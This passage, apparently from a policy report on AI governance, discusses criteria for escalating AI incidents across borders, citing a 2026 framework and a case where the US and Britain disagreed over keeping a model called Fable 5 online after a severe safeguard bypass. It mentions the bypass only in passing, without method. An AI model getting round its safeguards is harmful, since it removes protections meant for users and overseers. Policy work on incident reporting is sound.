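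Deciding whom to tell also needs its own rules, especially across borders. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common criteria for when a country should escalate an AI incident internationally, while leaving each government free to choose its response. The framework covers incidents, not bypasses that testers have only demonstrated. A similar rule for severe bypasses could have required the United States to share its evidence with Britain in June, even if the two governments disagreed about whether Fable 5 should stay online.
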